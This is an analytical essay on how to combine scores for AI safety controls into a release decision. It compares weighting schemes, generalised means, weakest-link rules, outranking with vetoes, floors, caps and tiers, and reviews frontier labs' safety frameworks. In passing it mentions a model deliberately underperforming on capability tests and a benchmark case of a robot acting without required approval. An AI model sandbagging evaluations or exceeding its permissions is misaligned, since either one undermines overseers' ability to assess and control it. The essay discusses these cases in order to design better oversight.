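The domain weights have little effect on the ranking. The squared correlation between a domain's letter grades and the overall scores is 0.68 for current harms and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the other five domains, so companies that do well in one domain mostly do well in the rest. When the scores are calculated from the letter grades, the nine companies rank in the same order whether the domains count equally or in proportion to their number of indicators. The weights have a much larger effect on the scores themselves. Anthropic would get about 3.3 if only information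 sharing counted and about 1.3 if only existential safety did. A release decision depends on the scores themselves, so its weights need to be set more carefully than those of a ranking.

### The case for letting reviewers decide

The reviewers probably did not weight the indicators evenly, and the Future of Life Institute did not want them to. Letting reviewers choose the weights helps when one finding is much worse than the designers of an index expected. Under even weights, dropping from an A to an F on safety incidents would lower a company's grade for current harms by only 4.0/9, or 0.44. The reviewers could lower the grade further, and the Institute reports that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong test results.

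The Institute admits that this freedom makes it harder to keep judgments consistent between reviewers and between domains. For example, the Index describes six companies as seeking defence work, but reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic. In the governance domain, some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate at companies with no published whistleblowing policy, while others noted that these companies also had no reported incidents of retaliation.

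Outsiders also cannot work out which weights the reviewers used, because the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The panel gained a member this year, so a company's grade may have changed partly because the graders changed. Both problems are tolerable in a public ranking with seven independent experts. In a release decision, where reviewers may work for the company and know which answer it wants, unstated weights make it too easy to reach that answer. Reviewers should write down their weights before they see the scores and give a reason if they depart from them.

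### Equal weights

Most composite indicators give every indicator the same weight. Equal weighting is simple, hard to manipulate once the list of indicators is fixed, and sensible if nobody can defend anything better. But the OECD warns that it can disguise a lack of evidence and is still a choice of weights.

The result also depends on whether the assessors weight each control or each pathway equally. In the invented release, the plain average of 76.25 weights each control equally, so misuse and damaging actions, with three controls each, get three eighths of the total weight apiece, and theft, with one control, gets one eighth. If the assessors first average the controls on each pathway and then give the three pathways and incident response a quarter each, the total is (86.7 + 83.3 + 20 + 80) / 4 = 67.5, and the release fails. Weighting by pathway is easier to defend because a company can't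 reduce the weight of theft by adding another misuse filter.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose *EmbodiedGovBench*, a test of whether robots stay within their permissions and under human control. Its score has 22 adjustable weights, and they acknowledge that they calibrated none of them with data. They use equal weights, which they call a neutral default, but an item in the smallest of the four groups of measurements counts for 1/12 of the total and one in the largest for 1/24, because the groups contain three, four, five and six items.

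In a worked example from Qin and colleagues, a robot looking for a mug opens a cabinet without the required approval from its supervisor. The robot would still score about 0.88 out of 1 if it had perfect results on everything the example does not mark down. Qin and colleagues recommend reporting each dimension separately and comparing at least three sets of weights, which would make such a problem easier to notice.

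The OECD points out that giving more weight to the controls with the best data favours whatever is easy to measure. For an AI release, this would usually mean more weight for filters, which a team can test thousands of times, and less for protection against a skilled thief.

### Asking experts

In budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and each indicator's weight is the average number of points it receives. The OECD considers the method transparent and quick, but advises against using it for more than 10 to 12 indicators because the task becomes too demanding. It would therefore be manageable for eight controls but not for the Index's 37 indicators.

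The experts who set the weights should know the whole subject. In the OECD's example, biodiversity experts, not ornithologists, should weight a biodiversity index. Likewise, the team that built the misuse classifier should not set its weight. Experts may also give points to whatever they think needs urgent attention, even if it matters less overall. Averaging their points hides disagreement, since a control gets the same weight whether two experts each give it 20 points or one gives it 40 and the other gives it none.

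In pairwise comparison, also called the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare indicators two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. The weights are then calculated as the principal eigenvector of the table of answers. For n indicators there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which means 28 questions for eight controls and 666 for 37 indicators.

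Only n − 1 comparisons are necessary, and the extra ones reveal contradictions. An expert who rates refusals twice as important as monitoring, and monitoring three times as important as incident response, should rate refusals six times as important as incident response. The method measures how far the answers depart from this pattern, and a common rule of thumb is to accept an inconsistency ratio below 0.1. An expert whose answers meet this threshold may still have misjudged how much each control matters.

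Both methods treat people's judgments of importance as rates for trading one control's score against another's. Conjoint analysis instead estimates those rates from people's choices between complete scenarios, but it needs many respondents. More simply, a company with five experts can ask them whether they accept the trade-offs their weights imply. If they gave model-weight security 24 points and the classifier 12, somebody should ask whether they would accept losing one point on protection against theft to gain two on the classifier. If they would not accept that loss for any gain elsewhere, a weighted average is the wrong rule for model-weight security.

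### Letting the data choose

Principal components analysis finds the combinations of indicators that capture most of the variation in a dataset, and some index makers derive weights from them. This removes personal opinion from the choice of weights and reduces double counting. But the OECD stresses that such weights only correct for overlap and do not measure importance. They can also change with the method used to extract the components. In its technology index, university enrolment gets a weight of 0.16 with one standard method and 0.02 with another.

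The method is close to useless for safety controls. A single release provides no variation to analyse. Even with data on many releases, the method could give very little weight to the only protection against theft, just as statistical methods of shortening the list could remove that protection.

The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country the weights that make it look best relative to the others. Governments cannot complain about unfair weights, because any other set would have lowered their score. This makes sense if countries legitimately have different priorities, but not for a release decision. With a fixed benchmark of 100 for every control and no limits on the weights, the method would count only the invented release's best controls and give it a 90. The least favourable weights would be more informative, and without limits they produce 20, the same as the weakest-link rule.

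The OECD handbook ranks the same 23 countries with five methods, which shows how much the choice can matter:

| Method | Finland | South Korea | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Factor analysis (based on principal components) | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Benefit of the doubt | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Budget allocation | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Pairwise comparison | 1 | 2 | 16 |

Finland leads with every method because it does well on most indicators. Norway's results are more uneven, so its rank depends heavily on which indicators count most. The invented release resembles Norway in this respect, with seven scores of 80 or more and one of 20.

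### Weights from estimated risk reduction

The most defensible exchange rate between two controls is how much harm a point on each would prevent. Let a be the number of attempts on a threat pathway and h the harm from each success. If the controls on the pathway fail independently, which is often too optimistic, the expected harm is a × h × (the product of their miss rates). In the invented release, one more point lowers a control's miss rate by one percentage point. The harm this prevents is:

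0.01 × a × h × (the product of the other controls' miss rates)

Each control's weight should be proportional to this amount. The table shows how many successes an extra point prevents per 10,000 attempts, leaving out a and h.

| Control | Miss rates of the other controls on its pathway | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trained refusals | 10% × 20% | 2 |
| 2. Misuse classifier | 10% × 20% | 2 |
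| 3. Account monitoring | 10% × 10% | 1 |
| 4. Action filter | 10% × 20% | 2 |
| 5. AI action reviewer | 20% × 20% | 4 |
| 6. Stop-and-rollback procedure | 20% × 10% | 2 |
| 7. Model-weight security | No other controls | 100 |

If attempts on the three pathways were equally common and equally harmful, model-weight security would get 88% of the weight (100/113), and the weighted average of these seven controls would be 27.6. Incident response needs a separate estimate because it reduces the harm from each successful attempt, not the number of successful attempts.

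The weights are uncertain because nobody knows a and h very well. If there are 1,000 misuse attempts for every attempted theft, but a theft does 100 times as much harm, a point on model-weight security is worth 5 points on the classifier, rather than 50 as before. Assessors can still use evidence to argue about these estimates, which is harder to do with a statement that theft is "three times as important".

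The weights also change with the scores. If the company switched off account monitoring, an extra point on the classifier would prevent 10 successes per 10,000 attempts, up from 2 with monitoring on. A fixed set of weights is therefore accurate only for small changes in the scores.

Anyone who has all these estimates can also calculate the risk on each pathway and compare it with the risk tolerance, without an average. The derived weights are more useful for deciding which control to improve next. If every control is about equally hard to improve by a point, the company should start with model-weight security under both sets of assumptions.

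## Choosing between an average and a weakest-link rule

In a weighted average, a gain in one control offsets a loss in another at the same rate, however weak the second control already is. The OECD handbook illustrates the problem with two countries that both average 6 on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four.

AI models also score unevenly across risks. *DeepSight* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing language model safety, ranks models by their average score over nine kinds of risk. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the highest average but the lowest score of any model on manipulation. GLM-4.5-Air had the lowest average but the top score in another category.

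A weakest-link rule prevents a high score from offsetting a low one, but it uses only the lowest score. Other rules fall between an average and a weakest-link rule.

### One formula for four rules

The generalised mean of the scores x_i, with weights w_i that add up to 1, is:

M_p = (w_1 x_1^p + w_2 x_2^p + … + w_n x_n^p)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how heavily low scores count. The formula gives the weighted arithmetic mean from the previous section when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1.

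The formula has no value at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. For small p, x^p is close to 1 + p ln x, so ln M_p is close to the weighted average of the logarithms. This gives:

M_0 = x_1^(w_1) × x_2^(w_2) × … × x_n^(w_n)

As p falls towards −∞, the combined score approaches the lowest individual score, which is the result under the weakest-link rule. At p = −5, a score of 20 already adds 1,024 times as much to the sum as a score of 80 with the same weight.

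The table applies these rules to the invented release, with equal weights.

| Rule | p | Score | Pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 76.25 | Passes |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 70.3 | Passes |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 60.0 | Fails |
| Generalised mean | −5 | 30.3 | Fails |
| Minimum | −∞ | 20 | Fails |

The same eight controls pass or fail depending on the rule used to combine them. They pass only narrowly under the geometric mean, and they fail under a power mean with any exponent below about −0.04.

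The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the assessors decided that a score of 10 was already worthless, made it the new zero and stretched the rest of the scale so that it still ended at 100. The pass mark would fall from 70 to 66.7 and the geometric mean from 70.3 to 64.1, so the release would fail. With the arithmetic mean, the release would pass on both scales.

A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) faced this problem when it applied the generalised mean to published scores for ten mental abilities of AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an arithmetic mean of 58% but scored zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, which gave GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A replacement a hundred times larger, though still tiny, would have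 raised this to about 25%.

To avoid choosing a single exponent, Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then scores 24%, and the invented release would score about 69.6 and narrowly fail. But the range of p is also a choice. Fourati supports it by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test on which two versions of the model scored roughly 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because percentages from unrelated tests can be close by chance.

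### How much one control can make up for another

The exchange rate between two controls, in points on k per point lost on j, is called the rate of substitution. For small changes, it is the effect of x_j on the total divided by the effect of x_k. Differentiating the generalised mean gives the effect of x_j:

∂M_p/∂x_j = w_j x_j^(p−1) M_p^(1−p)

Dividing this by the same expression for control k gives:

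rate = (w_j / w_k) × (x_k / x_j)^(1−p)

The rate equals the ratio of the weights when p = 1, but with a lower p it rises as control j gets worse relative to control k.

Economists describe how easily one thing replaces another by its elasticity of substitution. Here it is the percentage change in the ratio x_k / x_j that goes with a 1% change in the rate. Taking logarithms of the last formula gives:

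ln(rate) = ln(w_j / w_k) + (1 − p) ln(x_k / x_j)

A 1% rise in the ratio of the scores therefore raises the rate by (1 − p)%. The elasticity is the reciprocal, 1/(1 − p). It is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean, 1/2 for the harmonic mean and 0 for the minimum.

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues use these quantities to define three classes of rule. Under full compensation, the rate is constant, so good scores can offset any shortfall, and the gain needed per point of shortfall stays the same. Under partial compensation, good scores can still offset a shortfall, but the gain needed per point rises as the shortfall grows. Under no compensation, other scores cannot raise the total above the level that the limiting score allows.

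The geometric and harmonic means both belong to the middle class, but they treat the invented release very differently.

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on account monitoring (now 80) that offset one point on model-weight security (now 20) | 1 | 4 | 16 | No number is enough |
| Rise in the total from 10 more points on model-weight security | 1.25 | 3.7 | 8.6 | 10 |
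| Rise in the total from 10 more points on the misuse classifier | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lowest score on model-weight security that can pass if the other seven controls score 100 | 0 | 5.8 | 22.6 | 70 |

The second and third rows show the main attraction of a lower exponent. A company can raise its arithmetic mean by working on whichever control is easiest to improve, but the geometric mean gives it a reason to work on its worst one. The OECD makes the same argument for using the geometric mean to compare countries.

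As the last row shows, a release that stops only about 6% of theft attempts would pass under the geometric mean if everything else were perfect. The assessors would need an exponent of about −6 to rule out scores below 50 on any one control, and stating a minimum of 50 would be much easier.

If the assessors want partial compensation, they can derive the exponent p from a trade-off they would accept. Suppose they would accept losing one point on a control that scores 20 only if an equally weighted control that scores 80 gained at least r points. Then 4^(1−p) = r, so p = 1 − ln r / ln 4. For example, r = 8 gives p = −0.5. If no gain would be enough, they need a rule without compensation.

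The value of one control can also depend on the others, and no choice of exponent accounts for this. In every generalised mean, the rate of substitution between two controls depends only on their own scores and weights. The OECD explains that adding up scores makes sense only if the trade-off between any two indicators is independent of the rest, and calls this a very strong condition. In its example, four air pollutants together harmed plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. Safety controls often break the condition too, as the misuse classifier and account monitoring did in the previous section.

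### SaferAI's ranking under other rules

SaferAI's total for each company's safety framework is the arithmetic mean of its scores on four dimensions. The table shows these totals recalculated from the published percentage scores, with ranks in brackets.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
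|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.25 (1) | 32.4 (2) | 21 (2) |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.25 (2) | 33.0 (1) | 28 (1) |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24.25 (3) | 23.0 (3) | 17 (3) |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.25 (4) | 20.8 (4) | 15 (4) |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20.5 (5) | 19.7 (5) | 12 (5) |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18.25 (6) | 15.9 (7) | 7 (9=) |
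| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 17.75 (7) | 17.1 (6) | 11 (6=) |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16.0 (8) | 13.9 (9) | 5 (11=) |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 15.5 (9) | 14.9 (8) | 11 (6=) |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11.0 (10) | 10.8 (10) | 8 (8) |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10.0 (11) | 9.2 (11) | 7 (9=) |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 7.75 (12) | 7.4 (12) | 5 (11=) |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point on the arithmetic mean, but OpenAI leads on the geometric mean and the minimum. The two swap places at an exponent of about 0.4. Across the three rules, in that order, Microsoft falls from sixth to seventh to joint ninth because it scores only 7% for risk identification. xAI falls from eighth to ninth to joint eleventh because it scores only 5% for risk treatment. Companies with more even scores move less, and those in third, fourth and fifth place stay there under all three rules.

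Da Silva Vieira and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked ten invented countries with 17 methods. Thirteen of the other 16 rankings were close to the arithmetic-mean ranking, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. The countries with extreme strengths and weaknesses changed rank the most, mainly under the two methods that derived their weights from the data.

Anthropic therefore ranks first only if its 49% for governance is allowed to offset its 21% for risk analysis and evaluation. Governance includes oversight and auditing, while risk analysis and evaluation includes setting a risk tolerance and danger thresholds. A reader who doubts that good oversight can make up for vague thresholds has a reason to prefer OpenAI's framework.

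The scores describe only the companies' documents, and Anthropic has since replaced its own, so they don't show that OpenAI is the safer company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates the new version to 24 February 2026.

Rounding could explain the lead on the geometric mean. SaferAI gives the dimension scores as whole percentages, and if all the rounding had gone against Anthropic, Anthropic's unrounded score would be ahead by 32.9 to 32.5. The seven-point gap between the minimums is too large to come from rounding.

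Both companies score lowest in risk analysis and evaluation, which is also the industry's weakest dimension. SaferAI calculated that a framework matching the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54% overall, with 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. Under the weakest-link rule, even this framework would score 39% overall.

### Testing the weakest-link rule

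*Position* (2026), a paper on how far people can trust AI evaluation scores, recommends using the minimum score by default in safety-critical evaluations. It argues that when dimensions depend on one another in series, so that one must hold before the next matters, the whole cannot be more reliable than its least reliable part. It can be much less reliable, because if eight independent steps each work 90% of the time, all eight work only 43% of the time. The argument doesn't apply to controls that back each other up, since a strong one can stop what a weak one misses.

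With the minimum, nobody has to agree on how much strength in one control offsets weakness in another, and a company cannot raise its score by adding more controls of a kind it is already good at. The minimum also works with ordinal scores. In the earlier example, where renumbering the levels reversed the order of two frameworks, the minimum puts framework B first under either numbering.

The scores still have to be comparable across controls. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on combining AI benchmarks, points out that putting a legal score and a quantitative score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make a gain of 0.05 worth the same on both. Taking the minimum doesn't require comparing gains, but it does require that a 60 on one control be worse than a 65 on another. If the two scales mean different things, the rule can identify the wrong control as the weakest.

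The main drawback of the weakest-link rule is that it ignores improvements to every control except the lowest-scoring one. Fourati rejects it as a measure of progress for this reason. If the invented release's misuse classifier improved from 90 to 99, it would miss a tenth as many harmful requests, but the overall score would stay at 20. All the other controls could also fall to 20 without changing the overall score, so a company that tracked only the minimum could lose most of its protection without noticing.

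For the same reason, the minimum produces ties, including three among the twelve companies in SaferAI's ranking. One is between Microsoft and Naver, although Microsoft's arithmetic mean is almost twice as high. Assessors can break ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on.

The minimum also exaggerates measurement error. Suppose eight controls each have a true score of 80, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The arithmetic mean would usually be within two points of 80. The expected minimum is about 73, because the rule always selects the lowest measurement. In about one in six such releases, the minimum would fall below 70.

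The effect grows with the number of controls. With 30 controls, the expected minimum would be 69.8, below the pass mark, even though every control's true score is 80. This would give a company a reason to measure fewer controls. Testing the lowest-scoring control again with new cases reduces the problem, because a control that came last through bad luck will usually score higher the second time. In the invented release, bad luck is not a plausible explanation for model-weight security's score, which is 60 points below the next lowest.

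### Outranking with a veto

Outranking methods compare options directly instead of calculating a total. The best known are the ELECTRE family. In the definition given by *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020), one option outranks another if it is at least as good on a sufficiently important set of criteria and unacceptably worse on none. In the simplest version, option a outranks option b if it meets two conditions:

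1. The weights of the criteria on which a scores at least as high as b add up to at least λ, the majority threshold.
2. On no criterion j does a score lower than b by more than v_j, the veto threshold.

One variant, ELECTRE TRI, sorts options into categories by comparing them with profiles that mark the boundaries between categories. A release could be compared with a profile of what the company considers acceptable. Suppose the profile is 70 on every control, all eight weights are equal, λ is 0.75 and every veto threshold is 30. The invented release reaches the profile on seven of the eight controls, which is 87.5% of the weight and more than the 75% that λ requires. But it fails because it falls 50 points short on model-weight security, which is enough to trigger the veto.

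With these numbers, a release can miss the profile on two controls if neither scores below 40. A control that scores 100 helps no more than one that scores 70, so in this respect the method is stricter than the harmonic mean. It is more forgiving than requiring at least 70 on every control.

Other versions replace the sharp cut-offs with gradual ones. In ELECTRE III, a control that falls slightly short still counts partly in the option's favour. As the shortfall grows, the control begins to count against the option, and beyond the veto threshold it blocks the option completely. *Electre-Score* (2019), which adapts the method to produce scores, also uses a graded index to measure how strongly each criterion counts against an option.

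Weights in these methods act like votes, so according to the OECD they can express importance. A company could therefore use its experts' importance ratings directly as the weights.

The drawback is the number of values somebody has to choose. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) lists the parameters that full ELECTRE TRI needs. For eight controls and two categories, these are eight weights, a profile of eight values, a majority threshold and 24 other thresholds, or 41 numbers in all. The simple version above still needs 25. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues know of no official composite indicator that uses ELECTRE, and its complexity is probably one reason.

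### Majority votes between systems

Some methods compare systems in pairs and count how many criteria favour each one. Without a veto, these methods do not protect against a single critical shortfall. If a competing release scored 75 on all eight controls, the invented release would beat it by seven controls to one, and would still do so if it had no protection against theft.

Country C, one of the ten invented countries in da Silva Vieira and colleagues' comparison, is a similar case. It has the worst result on both environmental indicators. The geometric mean and the minimum put it in joint last place, but the Copeland method puts it sixth. The Copeland method scores each country by the number of rivals it beats minus the number it loses to.

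Experts call such methods non-compensatory in a strict sense that goes back to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in which a preference depends only on which option is better on each criterion, not by how much. A huge lead on one criterion therefore can't make up for being slightly worse on several others, but a disastrous result also counts no more than a slightly worse one. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues conclude that a method's class is a poor guide to its behaviour, so assessors should test how it treats a very uneven set of scores.

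Majority votes can also produce a cycle. The OECD repeats an example from the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century scholar of voting, in which 33 of 60 indicators favour country a over b, 42 favour b over c, and 35 favour c over a. The Kemeny–Young method resolves the cycle by choosing the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise comparisons. Here that ranking is b, c, a, which agrees with 104 of the 180 comparisons.

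The Borda count avoids circles by giving points for each place in a ranking, but removing the last-placed option can reverse the order of the others. In another OECD example, countries a, b, c and d get 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. If d drops out, a, b and c get 6, 7 and 8.

These methods can be useful for ranking systems when we know only which one did better on each test. They are a poor fit for a release decision, because there may be no rivals to compare against, and beating an unsafe system would not show that the system is safe.

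### Which rule to use

The arithmetic mean suits scores that are close substitutes, such as results from several test sets for trained refusals. It is easy to explain, and errors in the separate scores partly cancel out.

Averaging is much harder to defend for severe risks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) averages several aspects of how dependably AI agents work, but leaves safety out of the total. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still get a high average score. The paper therefore reports a separate safety score, based on how often an agent breaks the rules and how severe the consequences are.

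The geometric and harmonic means work best for progress reports and public indices that should reward companies for fixing their worst areas. Anyone who uses them should publish the exponent, the zero point of each scale and the method for handling zero scores, since any of these can change the result.

The minimum is the best of the simple rules when every score covers a separate threat and all the threats matter. It needs a small number of well-measured scores, and the company should keep reporting the rest so that it notices when they change. Outranking with a veto is a reasonable alternative if the assessors can say which shortfalls are unacceptable but can't agree on how much a gain in one score should offset a loss in another.

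A system can also use different rules at different levels, in which case their order matters. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* offers a worst-case setting that takes a model's lowest score on each test item and then averages these scores over a group of items. This catches a model that answers a question safely in one wording and dangerously in another, but the average can still hide a very bad result on one item. For a release decision, it is safer to combine the controls on each threat pathway first and then look at the worst pathway.

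The same tool can combine the safety score s with a capability score c, using a weighted geometric mean, s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w. With w = 0.5, a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets 60, and so does a model with a safety score of 40 and a capability score of 10. The combined score makes some sense as a description of risk, because a less capable model can usually do less damage. But it lets low capability compensate for poor safety, so a release decision should consider the two scores separately.

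In the invented release, the company will tolerate 5% of attempts to steal the model succeeding, but its only control against theft misses 80% of them. The release is therefore not ready, as the harmonic mean and the minimum correctly indicate. The arithmetic and geometric means wrongly rate it as ready.

Even the minimum rule would give the wrong answer if the company raised its model-weight security score to 70. Every control would then reach the pass mark, but 30% of theft attempts would still succeed, six times as many as the company accepts. That control needs a score of 95 to meet the company's tolerance, and a rule that sets the same pass mark of 70 for all eight controls can't require that.

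## Using hard requirements, score caps and tiers

A separate rule for one control can set a higher standard than a common pass mark does. Assessors have three ways to do this, all of which let the company keep a total score.

A floor is a hard requirement on one control. If control j has a floor f_j, the release passes only if x_j is at least f_j and the total also reaches the pass mark. A cap limits the total when a control fails. The final score is then min(S, c), where S is the ordinary total and c is the cap. If several controls fail, the lowest cap applies. A release reaches a tier only if it meets every item on that tier's list.

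Suppose the company in the invented example sets a floor of 50 for every control. The release fails despite its average of 76.25, because model-weight security scores 20. If the company raised that score to 50, the average would rise to 80 and the release would pass, although half of theft attempts would still succeed. The company tolerates a success rate of only 5%, so the floor for this control should be 95.

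| Score on model-weight security | 20 | 50 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight controls | 76.25 | 80 | 85.6 |
| Floor of 50 on every control | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Floor of 95 on model-weight security | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Total with a cap of 60 if model-weight security is below 95 | 60 | 60 | 85.6 |
| Highest tier, if tier 1 needs 50 on every control and tier 2 needs 80 | None | 1 | 2 |

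A cap below the pass mark blocks a release just as a floor does. A cap of 75 would let the invented release through with a slightly lower score, so it would work only as a warning. With a cap of 60, the total stays at 60 whether the other seven controls are excellent or adequate, so the company should also report the uncapped total.

Tiers that require the same minimum score on every control give the same result as the weakest-link rule, rounded down to the nearest tier. Tiers are more useful when the requirements differ between controls or include some that can't sensibly be scored, such as rehearsing the incident response plan.

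The risk tolerance directly sets a minimum score only for a control that stands alone, such as model-weight security. For misuse, the 0.5% limit applies to three controls together, and many combinations of scores could meet it, so setting a minimum for any one of them takes judgment.

### Two scoring systems from computer security

The US Defense Department scores contractors on NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much damage the gap could do. Most requirements earn no partial credit. The possible deductions total 313 points, so the lowest possible score is −203.

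The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's programme for checking contractors, adds hard requirements to this score. Under the rule that took effect in December 2024, a contractor at Level 2 can get a conditional certification with some items still open if it scores at least 88, which is 80% of the maximum. Each open item must be worth one point, except for encryption that works but lacks federal validation, which is worth three points. A few one-point items, such as keeping logs of physical access, can't stay open. The contractor has 180 days to close the open items, or the conditional status expires.

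A contractor with 22 minor gaps can therefore pass with a score of 88, while another with a single five-point gap fails with 105. If the pass mark were the only rule, both would pass. An AI developer could copy this design by deciding before the assessment which controls may be unfinished at release and for how long.

SSL Labs, a free service from the security company Qualys, grades how well a web server sets up encrypted connections and caps the grade for certain weaknesses. It weights supported protocols at 30%, key exchange at 30% and cipher strength at 40%, and a total of 80 or more normally earns an A. A server that accepts TLS 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, has a 2048-bit key and uses ciphers of 128 to 256 bits scores 95, 90 and 90, for a total of 91.5. But since 2020, support for the outdated TLS 1.0 has capped its grade at B. A server with the Heartbleed flaw, which lets attackers read its memory,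 gets an F whatever its total.

The caps let Qualys respond to a newly discovered weakness without recalculating the weights. But a server's grade can fall overnight even though nobody has changed the server, so anyone who tracks grades over time needs to know which version of the rules produced each grade.

### How the first AI safety frameworks combined risks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated a model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The overall rating was the highest of the four, which is the weakest-link rule applied to risks instead of controls. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its overall rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

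In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk overall solely because of its persuasion score, since the other three categories were low. The next version of OpenAI's framework, in April 2025, no longer tracked persuasion. When the overall rating is set by the highest-risk category, removing a category can lower that rating but never raise it, so changes to the list of categories deserve as much scrutiny as changes to scores.

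Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used tiers called AI Safety Levels. Each level of capability came with a set of protections. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called itself a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

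### Paired thresholds

By then, both companies had adopted paired thresholds, which require a certain level of control once a model reaches a certain level of danger. The required score on a control therefore depends on what the model can do. In the invented release, the company might accept a score of 50 on model-weight security for a weak model, because a thief would gain little from it, but require 95 for a model that can break into well-defended computers.

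Either side of a pair can fail. If tests underestimate the model's abilities, the stricter requirement never comes into force, no matter how well the company would have met it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers one such case, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes this, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities.

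The 2025 framework sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches "High" in any area needs stronger security, and in either of the first two it also needs safeguards against misuse before outside release. At "Critical", safeguards must be in place even during development. The framework no longer combines the three areas into one level, so a model has to meet the requirements for each area separately.

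Much of this still depends on judgment, because the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the standard for High as too vague to show how much assurance is enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice.

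OpenAI applied the rule for Critical in 2026. The framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still on hold, but some training and evaluation already met the new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company has since released the model.

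The threshold did slow the work, at considerable cost. But the framework had not defined the Critical standard, so OpenAI was defining it when it already had a model that needed to meet it. A company in that position has a strong incentive to choose a standard it can reach quickly. OpenAI also announced in August that it would revise the framework.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs "critical capability levels" with security levels from the research institute RAND, which rank defences by the strongest attacker they could stop. For example, it recommends security level 2 for a model that gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Before a general release, a company governance body has to find the safety case adequate for each capability level the model has reached. The framework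 doesn't set a score that the safety case must reach. It also warns that whether Google adopts some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the capability thresholds but separates the company's own plans for models that reach them from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For a model that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security at about RAND's level 4. For its own models, it promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons.

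Anthropic, for instance, promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first version it deployed. This sets a minimum based on what the company had already achieved rather than on an acceptable level of risk, so a more dangerous model could meet it and still be too risky.

For future capability levels, Anthropic has replaced specific lists of controls, which it found too rigid, with a requirement for a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets a developer use a better control that nobody had thought of when the list was written, but it also makes the requirement harder to check. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide.

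Anthropic's firmest requirements are now procedural. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, disclose where it has removed material, and share the full text with at least 200 employees. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

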